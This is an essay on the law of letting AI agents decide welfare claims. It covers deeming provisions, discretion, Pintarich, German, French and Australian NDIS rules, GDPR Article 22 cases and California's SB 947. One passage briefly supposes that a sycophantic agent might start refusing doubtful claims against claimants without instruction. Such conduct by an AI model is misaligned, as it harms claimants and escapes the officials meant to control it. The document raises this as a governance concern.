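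An agent built on a large language model will run even on vague instructions. Older software needed a number for how bad a wrongful refusal was compared with a wrongful payment, so officials had to decide on one. Now they can skip that decision, and the agent's behaviour will settle the trade-off without anyone in the office having chosen it.

Coglianese and Lehr also reassured readers that people would keep making the most consequential decisions because nobody could specify them precisely enough for a machine. That protection has weakened. In 2025 DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Ascher's *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026) describes such efforts as having barely any human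 oversight.

The constitutional argument about delegation probably still holds for AI agents, since the test applies to the statute and not to the agent's instructions. But Coglianese and Lai also claimed that automation could make government more accountable because automated systems need precise goals. That claim doesn't apply to an agent whose instructions are as vague as the statute.

The argument from self-interest is also weaker. An agent has no business interests of its own, unlike a coal mine owner, but Coglianese and Lehr assumed that authorised officials would specify what the software optimises. A city that rents an agent didn't choose the goals the vendor trained the model to pursue. Language models also tend to tell users what they want to hear. If the city emphasises the housing budget in its instructions, the agent might start resolving doubtful cases against claimants without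 being told to.

The thermometer analogy works for some of what the agent does, such as looking up the brother's registered address. It doesn't work for deciding whether he "lives with" Maria, because there is no known correct answer to check the agent's answer against. The city can compare the agent's answers with those of officials or tribunals in old cases. This is well worth doing, but it measures agreement with earlier decision-makers, who may have been wrong. The FCC also kept the final judgement for itself in the radio case, which a city doesn't do if its agent interprets the rule and sends the refusal.

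Officials can still switch an agent off. Coglianese and Lehr admitted that people can't always supervise fast systems as they run, but thought that control afterwards would usually be enough. Such control is less reassuring when the agent has already acted, for example by emailing a landlord.

Testing for errors carries over best to agents, because a city can count an agent's mistakes on old claims even if nobody wrote an objective function. The agent might well make fewer mistakes than the clerks. But the result applies only to the version tested and to claims like those in the test, and the older evidence about bail and water pollution can't replace that test.

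Coglianese has been more cautious about language models than about earlier software. In a 2026 post on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, he argued that agencies can't rely solely on such models to escape their duty to understand a problem and assess the alternatives. The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence* makes the same argument, because these models can produce confident answers that contain errors. Since the objection is to relying "solely" on models, it leaves plenty of room for agents as assistants but much less for an agent that interprets the rule, decides the claim and writes the justification.

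### Responsible on paper

Critics of deeming provisions object that they make people responsible for decisions they don't control. The title of Ben Wagner's article, *Liable, But Not In Control?*, sums up the objection, and the Attorney-General's Department cites the article in support of human oversight. If the agent refuses four thousand claims overnight, the director has legally made all of those decisions but may not have influenced any of them. The public can blame the director, but that may do little to improve later decisions.

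Defenders can reply that, as *Carltona* recognised, ministers have always answered for decisions they never saw. This is a good answer to the objection that the responsible person must know about each case. The director may even have more control over a simple, predictable benefit calculator than over human staff.

Treating software as a tool of the office is a less complete answer for an agent. A minister controls unseen decisions through people who know the policy, can ask a superior about a strange case and may refuse an unlawful order. An office can design an agent to refer strange cases upwards, but a deeming provision doesn't require this. The person the law names may also understand the system least. Coglianese and Lehr warned in 2017 against leaving the design of an algorithm to junior analysts, who might not realise how far-reaching their choices were, while their superiors might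 not understand the details.

So the reply works only if the named official exercised real control over the agent, for example by approving its instructions, seeing the test results and deciding which cases it must refer to a person. Deeming provisions could require this. One option in the Attorney-General's Department's paper would oblige whoever authorises or controls a system to take reasonable steps to ensure that its decisions are consistent with the purposes of the Act. A director under that duty could be at fault for switching on an untested agent, even if they had never seen Maria's file.

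## The view that judgement must stay with a human official

Even if the director of housing took those steps and the agent performed well, some lawyers would still object to letting it decide claims under the hardship clause. Maria can only ask for help under that clause if her income really is over the limit. These lawyers argue that when a statute says the director "may" pay, a person must consider Maria's situation, be free to depart from the usual rule for her, and face possible blame for a bad choice.

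People who hold this view are usually happy for software to compare an income with a limit. In *The Future of Administrative Discretions*, Perry, a judge of the Federal Court of Australia, accepts that some decisions suit strict rules. But a conventional program needs a rule for which consideration prevails, and the High Court of Australia has said that in a discretionary decision no consideration necessarily prevails. The Administrative Review Council, which advised the Australian government, warned in 2004 that expert systems shouldn't automate the exercise of discretion.

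Perry's argument is partly moral. In the film *Eye in the Sky*, officials learn that a drone strike on suicide bombers would be lawful, although it will probably kill a girl selling bread nearby. Their agent on the ground bribes a boy to buy the rest of her loaves so that she will go home. The strike is already lawful, but pity leads someone to look for a better outcome. The example is fictional, and benefit offices probably rarely improvise like this, but the view is meant to protect this kind of mercy.

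### The rule against blanket rules

The legal basis for the view is the rule against *fettering* a discretion, which forbids the director to refuse every hardship claim under a blanket policy. The rule still allows officials to have policies. In *British Oxygen* (1970), a British ministry could give grants towards industrial equipment and had decided to refuse any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, so it got nothing. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that a ministry with thousands of applications may adopt something close to a rule, provided it is still willing to listen to an applicant who has something new to say.

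An Australian department failed that test in *Green v Daniels* (1977). The statute gave unemployment benefit to people who were out of work and had taken reasonable steps to find a job. The department's manual told staff to refuse school leavers until the summer holidays were over. Karen Green had left school and was looking for work. The High Court held that the department had applied its manual in place of the statute. The department had to reconsider her claim, but the court did not award her the benefit.

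Fixed-rule software can't take new information into account, so a program that refused hardship claims by formula would break this rule in every case. Keeping an official in the process doesn't by itself solve the problem. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to the Australian Senate from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) quote the New South Wales Ombudsman. The Ombudsman wrote in 2021 that a system's outputs are unlawful if automation means that an administrator no longer exercises genuine discretion in practice. The officer who signs the agent's drafts after thirty seconds would probably fail this test, even though a human technically made each decision.

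### A letter from the tax office

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the best-known case on whether a decision requires a human mental process, the taxpayer who wanted to rely on a computer-generated letter lost.

Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office a large sum, plus interest. The law let the office cancel the interest, and he asked it to. An official typed some details into a template system, which produced a letter in the deputy commissioner's name. The letter stated that the office agreed to accept a lump sum of about $839,000 by the end of January 2015, and that this sum included the interest. Pintarich paid. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake, that the sum had covered only the underlying debt, and that he still owed the interest.

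Pintarich argued that the letter recorded a decision to cancel the interest. Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court disagreed. In their view, a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process, and that conclusion must then be expressed outwardly. The letter was an outward expression, but the official who initiated it had never considered whether to cancel the interest. The tax office had therefore made no decision, and Pintarich couldn't hold it to what the letter said.

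Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", because departments already relied on automated systems to decide cases in bulk, often with no human involvement until somebody asked for a review. He would have judged the office's conduct by how it appeared from the outside. An office that sends a letter which any reader would take for a decision should have to defend it or admit an error. It shouldn't be able to disown the letter by pointing to what an official was or wasn't thinking, which the recipient has no way of knowing.

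The facts were unusual, since the template system was only supposed to produce a letter. But the majority's test would also cover systems that are meant to make decisions. If Maria's city had no deeming provision and let an agent decide claims, the agent's refusals and approvals would both lack the first element, and a family that had lived on the benefit for a year might discover that the city had never granted it.

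### Where Germany and France draw the line

Some legislatures have set a limit by statute instead of leaving it to the courts. Section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". The first condition resembles the Australian requirement of express authority, and the second prevents authorities from fully automating decisions under the hardship clause.

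In German law, whether a decision can be automated depends on how far courts defer to officials, and only loosely on how hard the question is. A margin of assessment exists where courts accept an authority's own evaluation, as with exam marks. Vague words alone don't create one, because courts decide for themselves what most vague terms mean. The law would therefore probably permit automated decisions on a phrase like "lives with", however much judgement it takes to apply.

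Other German statutes can set a different limit on full automation. Housing benefit comes under the social code, whose equivalent clause allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. This rule is more flexible, but it leaves open who would notice the reason. German procedural law partly addresses this by requiring an authority that uses automatic systems to consider relevant facts that the person has supplied and the automatic process would miss. If Maria wrote that her brother had moved out, somebody would have to take that into account.

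In France, the concern is more about systems that change. In 2018, its parliament widened the administration's power to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. A group of senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution. They argued that officials would give up their power to assess individual situations, and that self-learning systems would apply rules that nobody with authority had made.

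In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council upheld the law, but only because of its safeguards. The administration must tell the person, in the decision itself, that an algorithm was involved. The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not rely on the algorithm alone when deciding the appeal. The administration must also understand its system well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled the person's case. The Council inferred from this last duty that an algorithm can't be the sole basis of an individual decision if it can revise the rules it applies without the control and validation of the body responsible for it.

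This is harder to apply to an AI agent than it looks. Most language models don't learn from the cases they handle, so on a narrow reading the agent isn't revising its own rules. But the vendor's updates can change how the agent applies those rules, and a city that installs updates without testing them has arguably validated nothing. The duty to explain is the bigger obstacle, because it applies even to a model that never changes.

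### Australia's disability scheme

In August 2026, Australia went beyond the limit set by German law. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The Senate voted 28 to 12 for a bill that aimed to slow the growth of the scheme's costs and included powers to automate its administration, according to InDaily Queensland's *Sweeping NDIS changes get the green light* (2026). The automation powers took effect on 27 August, according to *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026), a guide from the disability organisation PWDA.

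As introduced in May, section 59B(4) let the chief executive of the agency running the scheme use computer programs for actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed this, and called it the most radical element of the automation provisions.

The power remained in the bill, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised explanatory memorandum* (2026), issued in August, still describes it. *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the department's summary of the main amendments made in July, lists one amendment on automation. It requires the agency to publish details of certain arrangements a week in advance. The department's list of last-minute Senate amendments, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment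 (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), includes none on automation.

The government's intended uses are more ordinary than the phrase "state of mind" suggests. For example, the agency may not pay a claim unless the chief executive is satisfied that it arrived on time and in the right form. Being satisfied is a state of mind, even when it only requires checking a date. The agency handles over 660,000 claims a day and can't have somebody form a state of mind about each. After *Pintarich*, a department would understandably want parliament's permission even to check dates by computer.

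The Act also restricts how a program may exercise judgement. Before automating an action of this kind, the chief executive must issue a "standard operating procedure", which works like a decision tree, listing circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from them. In the memorandum's illustration, circumstances A to D always lead to yes, E to H always lead to no, and a human decides every other case. A program might approve a cheap piece of equipment if it is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. Under section 59D(3), the chief executive must be satisfied that the listed circumstances are objective enough for a program to detect. The government concludes that truly discretionary questions stay with people.

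The chief executive, not the program, does the weighing, once and in advance, for everybody who fits the description. This is close to what happened to Karen Green under the department's manual, with the important difference that parliament has now authorised it. The word "always" would be risky in an ordinary policy, because staff would take it as an instruction not to listen.

The strongest of the objections Brennan and colleagues made is that the text allows far more than the government's examples. Only four sections on claims and plans are open to automation now, but the minister can add any other provision of the Act. If the addition involves judgement, the minister need only be satisfied that it is "appropriate". Parliament can veto the minister's additions but not the operating procedures, which contain the actual rules. Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, a hostile account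 of the bill's passage, reports that Senator David Pocock asked whether independent experts could check the algorithms themselves. The minister answered that the rules would be published.

Another objection is that mistakes are hard to correct. The chief executive can replace a program's decision with a better one, but can't delegate that power. Brennan and colleagues expect a bottleneck, with ordinary staff unable to fix errors they can plainly see. The chief executive doesn't have to consider a request, so the person affected comes as "a supplicant". The department says the restriction keeps responsibility at the top, but one executive can't look into many errors personally.

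The institute also feared that the law would remove internal review, in which a second official reconsiders the case. UTS (2026), the university that houses the institute, published a version of the argument by Santow and Sacher that presented this loss as fact. According to the memorandum, however, people keep whatever review rights they would have had against a human decision. The Act also lets the chief executive review a decision that a program made in their name. This objection seems weaker than the others, though it is less clear who will do these reviews in practice.

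Brennan and colleagues wanted a general rule against automating discretion, with an exception where the result clearly benefits the person affected. They pointed out in May that every example the government had given of automated judgement involved rejecting claims. The August memorandum, perhaps in response, includes an example in which cheap equipment is approved.

A rule close to theirs is now before parliament, in a bill that Kate Chaney introduced in September. According to a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would generally prevent the automation of discretionary judgements, with specified exceptions. It would regulate automation that other laws authorise, so it could restrict what the NDIS law has just allowed, depending on how wide the exceptions are. Chaney also wants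 officials to be able to override the machine in high-risk decisions, in response to an aged-care assessment tool that staff could not overrule. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quotes her telling parliament that automation, when done well, frees public servants for cases where judgement and empathy matter most. She is an independent, and private members' bills like hers rarely become law in Australia.

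### Whom the rule protects

Courts enforce the requirement of a human mind by holding that a decision is invalid or was never made. How much this protects the person affected depends on what the decision did. If an agent wrongly demands money from Maria, invalidity means she owes nothing. If it refuses her claim, invalidity means the claim must be decided again, and an official may also refuse it. If it grants her claim, invalidity means she loses what she was granted. Pintarich was in roughly that last position, and the rule protected the office that had made the mistake.

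At the other extreme, the NDIS law does not invalidate a program's action just because the safeguards were breached. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what the chief executive could validly have done, and notices must disclose when a program acted, but a failure to do either leaves the action's validity unaffected. The government has a serious reason for this, since doubt about thousands of payments a day could interrupt support for people who depend on it. Courts can still review the decisions and find them invalid on other grounds, but someone refused by an untested program can't overturn the refusal merely by proving that nobody tested the program.

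It would be fairer to make the rule one-sided. An office could let an agent approve hardship claims that meet published criteria, but reserve every refusal for an official. The agent's approvals would bind the office. Brennan and colleagues propose a similar exception for beneficial decisions, although they don't suggest that a mistaken approval should bind the office. However, some people would receive money wrongly, and where a budget is fixed, a generous award to one person may mean refusing another.

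A rule about discretion also protects people only while officials have discretion to exercise. A government that finds human judgement slow can amend the statute to replace discretion with fixed criteria. Perry warned about this in 2023 and asked for close scrutiny of any such move. The NDIS may be an example. Guardian Australia reported on an internal briefing about a separate reform of support plans, under which a computer program would generate the plans and staff would have no discretion to amend them. Brennan and colleagues add that an assessor who disagreed could only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. The agency replied that this is "not an automated system" because trained assessors conduct the interviews. If the early reports are right, a person will interview every applicant but will not be able to change the result. The new planning process now starts in April 2027,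 and the department has said that it still has to decide how much of it to automate.

### When the software can weigh a case

Much of the case against automating discretion assumes that software can't deal with anything unusual. That was a fair description of the systems Perry had in mind. Brennan and colleagues extend it to more advanced AI, which they say relies on patterns in data and is rarely capable of a nuanced assessment, "no matter how sophisticated the system". They don't support this with tests of language models, and the general claim looks out of date. An agent can read Maria's four-page letter, find that she lost her hours because she was caring for a sick child, compare this with the office's guidance, and explain why her case deserves an exception.

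This also challenges the legal tests. Under the NDIS law, a circumstance must be objective enough for a program to detect. In 2016, that ruled out anything that had to be gleaned from a therapist's report, but it no longer does. A chief executive could list "the equipment is consistent with the participant's plan" as a circumstance and leave an agent to find out whether it is true. The decision tree would still determine the outcome, but the agent would be exercising judgement when it found the facts, where the Act's limit is much weaker. The German rule holds up better because it depends on the kind of power the statute gives, regardless of what the software can do.

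There are still good reasons not to let an agent settle hardship claims alone, even if it writes about them well. One is that the same model would handle every claim, so a slight bias against people with gambling debts would amount to a policy that nobody had adopted or published. This would be an unusual form of fettering, because the agent would appear to consider each person individually. An office could check for such a bias by changing one fact at a time in old claims and seeing whether the decisions changed, but it could find only the biases it thought to test for.

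Another reason is that being skilled doesn't authorize an AI agent to decide, just as it wouldn't authorize a retired judge. The legislature left decisions about hardship to the director because somebody has to decide how generous the city should be and then defend that decision to its residents. This argument is stronger than the claims about what machines can't do.

Summers, in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, argues that the amount of human involvement should depend on how far a decision calls for empathy, judgement or discretion. In Maria's case, that could mean that no official calculates her income, but an official quickly checks whether her brother "lives with" her and holds a proper hearing on hardship. A court would find this approach harder to enforce than section 35a, because people will disagree about how much empathy a question needs.

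If an official keeps the hardship decision, the agent will probably still prepare the file. Perry noted that an official who relies on generative tools may fail to bring an independent mind to the case. An officer can disregard a risk score, but may find it much harder to disagree with three fluent paragraphs that quote Maria's letter and argue that her hardship isn't exceptional.

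## The view that people need a right against machine-only decisions

Reserving hardship claims for an official does little for Maria if the official finds it hard to disagree with the agent's draft. Another school of thought starts from the person affected and holds that Maria should be able to insist that a human handle her case, whether or not the statute gives anyone discretion. This right would cover the income calculation as well as the hardship clause, and apply to her bank as well as her city.

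The idea began in France. A 1978 law on computing and civil liberties barred public bodies and companies from judging someone's behaviour solely from an automated profile, and barred courts from relying on such a profile at all. A 1995 EU directive required member states to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions of this kind. The best-known version of the right is now Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied directly across the EU since 2018.

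Part of the worry is about profiling. A credit score reflects how similar people behaved, but an applicant may differ from them in a way the data doesn't record, and somebody has to listen to the applicant to find out. Maria's problem is simpler, because the city was wrong about who lives in her flat. But Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", so it probably applies to an ordinary income calculation too.

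### What Article 22 covers

Suppose Maria's city is in the EU. Article 22 gives her "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or "similarly significantly affects" her. Lawyers have argued about each of these conditions.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), reads the word broadly. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the credit agency in the case, the court held that the word covers not only formal rulings but any act that affects someone significantly enough, which can include calculating a probability.

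A decision is "solely" automated if no human has a real influence on the outcome. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data, so just pressing "send" isn't enough.

Refusing Maria's claim has a legal effect because it settles whether the city must pay her. Nobody has a legal right to a bank loan, but being refused one can affect her just as much. The GDPR's preamble lists automatic refusal of online credit and recruitment without human intervention as examples of decisions with such serious effects. It is unclear whether smaller effects, such as a two-week delay in a payment, also count.

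Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may use a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Only the second is much use to a housing office. Housing benefit isn't a contract, and people can't freely consent when they need the office's money for the rent. Germany's section 35a and the French law of 2018, for example, authorise such decisions.

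Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, the person still has at least the right to obtain human intervention, to give their side and to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures", but the CJEU has held that such a law must provide the same three rights. The law must also require organisations to reduce errors, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination.

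Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including health data. If the agent decides Maria's hardship claim on the basis of her child's illness, the city needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. A general law permitting automation isn't enough. Hardship letters often mention illness, so this could be a larger obstacle than the basic rule.

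### Who has to object

Lawyers long disagreed about how to read Article 22 of the GDPR. Some read it as a right that people had to invoke, so a machine's decision was lawful until somebody objected. The text does call it a right, and it appears beside the rights to have data erased and to object to its use, which people exercise by asking. Others read it as a prohibition, so an organisation could not automate the decision unless an exception applied.

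The exceptions fit the second reading better. People who have explicitly consented to an automated decision can still ask for human intervention. If everyone else also had to ask, the exception for consent would change very little.

In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU chose the second reading, holding that Article 22 lays down "a prohibition in principle" that applies even if no individual invokes a breach. Maria may not know that an agent refused her claim, so a right that depended on her objecting might do little to protect her. Under the Court's reading, the city needs its legal basis before the agent decides any claims.

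There is a reasonable case for the reading the Court rejected. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerks, a prohibition leaves everyone with the worse decision-maker until the legislature acts. The prohibition also covers approvals, which few people want a human to reconsider. If people instead had a right to invoke afterwards, scarce staff would focus on those who are unhappy with the result. But this depends on clear notices and on people having the time and confidence to complain, which those who have just lost half their income may lack.

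### A score that settles the matter

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and wanted it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also pointed out that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whether to lend.

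The regional data protection authority took no action, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges there noticed that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, because it had made no decision. The lender couldn't explain the score, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU closed the gap by holding that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Producing the score was therefore forbidden unless an exception applied. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, since the statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

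Verfassungsblog (2023) emphasises the importance of that factual finding. A score that lenders weighed against plenty of other evidence might not count as a decision. This makes the rule hard to apply in advance, because whether a supplier is making decisions depends on how its customers use the score.

The Court treated the "solely" condition as satisfied, with little discussion, because software calculated the score. It didn't examine what the bank's staff did afterwards. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the bank made no difference, since the staff followed the scores almost every time. If that is right, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 simply by adding a person at the end of the process.

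### Uber's reviewers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion by examining the reviewers. Drivers had brought the case after Uber's software flagged them for suspected fraud and the company deactivated their accounts. Uber argued that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

The appeal court disagreed. Uber hadn't shown that its staff had done much more than perform a symbolic act. It hadn't explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. The court treated the deactivations as solely automated, even though people had taken part in them.

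The ruling is useful because it makes the organisation prove that the review was real. Only the city can know how long an officer spent on Maria's file. An officer who signs a refusal after thirty seconds, with no training on the agent and no contact with Maria, looks a lot like the reviewers in Kraków. A city could respond by improving the review or merely by documenting it better, and a court may struggle to tell which it did. Experiments are needed to show whether reviewers whose work is well documented correct the machine's mistakes.

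### The explanation Maria could demand

Maria can't usefully contest a decision without knowing what it was based on. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that Article 22 covers. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what this requires.

A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the automated assessment.

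An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK needed the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that produced each value. The expert thought the company should also supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU instead requires the company to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person understands which of her data it used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, it may be enough to say how much different data would have changed the result.

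Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company that raises this objection must show the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. It also held that Austria's general rule against disclosing trade secrets to the people concerned was incompatible with the GDPR. A city that rents its agent would therefore have a weak answer for Maria or a judge if it said only that its vendor won't share the information.

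The kind of explanation the Court suggested, such as "Without your brother's income, you would be under the limit," would show Maria exactly what to dispute. She could also ask to see the personal data the city holds about her, which the Court treated as the proper way to check its accuracy. She has that right whether a person or a machine made the decision.

Explaining an agent's decision is harder than explaining a credit score. A log of its hundred steps is the kind of exhaustive description the Court rejected, though the city should keep one for later investigations. The agent can write a readable summary, but the duty is to explain the principles *actually* applied, and a summary written afterwards may not describe what led to the result.

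The right to information about the logic is also tied to Article 22. If an officer really decides Maria's claim after reading the agent's draft, the city may not owe her that information under the GDPR, however much the draft influenced the officer. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, fills part of this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, even if a human makes the final choice.

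Under Article 86, Maria could ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. She would have to believe that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, and the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her this right. The article doesn't entitle her to a human review. The Act's original timetable made the right available from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, on which Article 86 depends. The Council of the EU was due to approve the negotiated changes to the AI rules on 29 June, according to its *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026).

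### Britain goes its own way

Britain kept the GDPR in its domestic law after leaving the EU, but has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. For most personal data, organisations can now make solely automated decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions, as long as they provide safeguards. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists these safeguards as information about the decision and the chance to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

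Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, which is clearer than the EU wording. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on sensitive data, which would still apply to an agent deciding on Maria's letter about her sick child. Article 22C contains the safeguards. Article 22D allows a minister, with Parliament's approval, to specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to decide whether a thirty-second signature is enough.

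Britain has in effect adopted much of the reading that the CJEU rejected, since the machine may decide first and the person may ask for a human afterwards. Someone who contests a refusal could end up with similar protection in London and Berlin, but the difference is greater for people who never complain. The new British articles remove a restriction in data protection law, but they don't give the director of housing any power to hand over claims. The authority to decide still has to come from the housing statute.

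### An unfinished revision in Brussels

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed a change, as part of a package of amendments to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and dropped the language of a right. It would also have made clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

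That second change matters a good deal to companies. Under the present wording, a bank has trouble arguing that it needs software to decide on a loan when its own staff could do it. The new wording would remove that difficulty. Industry representatives welcomed the change, and the Commission maintained that the package as a whole wasn't meant to weaken protections. But EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, thought the change would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

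The member states appear to have been sceptical of the proposed changes to Article 22. Their first compromise text removed them, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes how that position treats personal data, AI training and cookies, but doesn't mention automated decisions. This omission is consistent with the changes having been dropped, but doesn't prove that they were.

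Final negotiations with the Council can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, and the Commission's wording could return during those talks. So as of December 2026, the old Article 22 is still the law, and the CJEU's reading of it as a prohibition still applies.

### California's rule for employers

California has applied this idea to employment. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the act bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies *primarily* on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information.

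A California bill will give workers the right to know that their employer used AI to discipline or dismiss them, and to ask for the data behind the decision (*The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*). These duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

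Newsom had vetoed a wider version in 2025 that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive quotes his objection that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use even the most harmless tools. The version he signed leaves out hiring, although applicants rejected by software may never reach a human.

California's category of primary reliance improves on Article 22 in one respect, because it covers decisions in which a person takes part but still relies heavily on software. Under European law, the protections mostly depend on whether a decision was solely automated. California also requires the person to find support for the result, which is more demanding than reading the software's conclusion and agreeing with it. If that support also comes from an agent, however, it may not be very independent.

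### Which of a hundred steps is the decision?

All these laws depend on somebody being able to identify the decision. That is fairly easy with a credit score, because the software produces one number. It is harder with Maria's agent, which takes many steps before it writes the letter and might take a hundred for a complicated claim.

The refusal is clearly a decision. But the agent may have settled the result much earlier, when it concluded that Maria's brother lives with her. Once it counted his income, the refusal followed arithmetically. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the earlier finding could itself count as a decision, because it played a determining role in the refusal.

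Applying Article 22 separately to every step that made a difference would be unworkable. Even the agent's choice of search terms could affect the outcome, and people don't want a notice about that. It seems more sensible to treat everything leading to the refusal as one decision, and to require the explanation and any human review to cover the finding that settled it. A reviewer who only rechecked the arithmetic would not address Maria's complaint.

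This also affects where a human should come in. Suppose the agent stops and asks an officer whether the brother lives with Maria, and the officer phones her before answering. The agent then does the sum and sends the letter without anyone checking it. The refusal is arguably not solely automated, because a person made the choice that mattered. If the officer instead only signs the finished letter, without examining the finding about the brother, a human may have had no real influence on the refusal.

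Some steps have effects of their own. After reading the agent's email, the landlord might decide not to renew Maria's lease, which could affect her as seriously as the refusal. The GDPR's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", so a lawyer could argue that the email counts, but an email asking for information is very different from the loan refusals that Article 22 was meant to cover. Even if Article 22 applied, its right to human intervention wouldn't help much, because nobody can make the landlord forget the email. Other data protection rules on disclosure would probably protect her better.

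An agent can also harm someone through delay or omission. If it puts Maria's claim at the bottom of the queue, or never mentions the hardship clause to the officer, she may have no letter to contest. Article 22's broad idea of a decision might cover such screening, much as the Australian court's reasoning did in *Davis*, but Maria would first have to find out about it.

### When an officer signs the agent's draft

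Most offices will probably start by having the agent draft decisions and an officer sign them. If the signature is a formality, the Amsterdam ruling suggests that the decision is still solely automated, and a court would not need to rely on *SCHUFA* to reach that conclusion. It is harder to classify the decision when an officer reads each file for twenty minutes and has full authority to disagree, but still accepts 98% of the drafts.

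There is a decent argument that *SCHUFA* covers draft refusals that officers nearly always accept. The banks' staff could also have ignored the score, but the CJEU focused on the fact that a low score almost always led to a refusal. It wanted to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 by labelling the decisive step as preparation, and these drafts could be decisive in the same way.

But the Court tied its reasoning to cases with three parties, in which one company produces the score, another acts on it and the customer can't get an explanation from either. Maria's city both runs the agent and makes the decision, so she has only one office to deal with, and the information gap that worried the Court needn't arise. As in *Consumers' Research*, a high rate of agreement with the agent proves little by itself, since the agent may usually be right.

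*SCHUFA* therefore probably doesn't make every well-reviewed draft an automated decision, though the judgment leaves room for argument. The case for extending it is stronger if a vendor runs the agent and won't reveal how it works. Data protection law may treat the vendor as only processing data on the city's instructions, but Maria's position would still look much like OQ's, with one organisation making the decision and another withholding the explanation.

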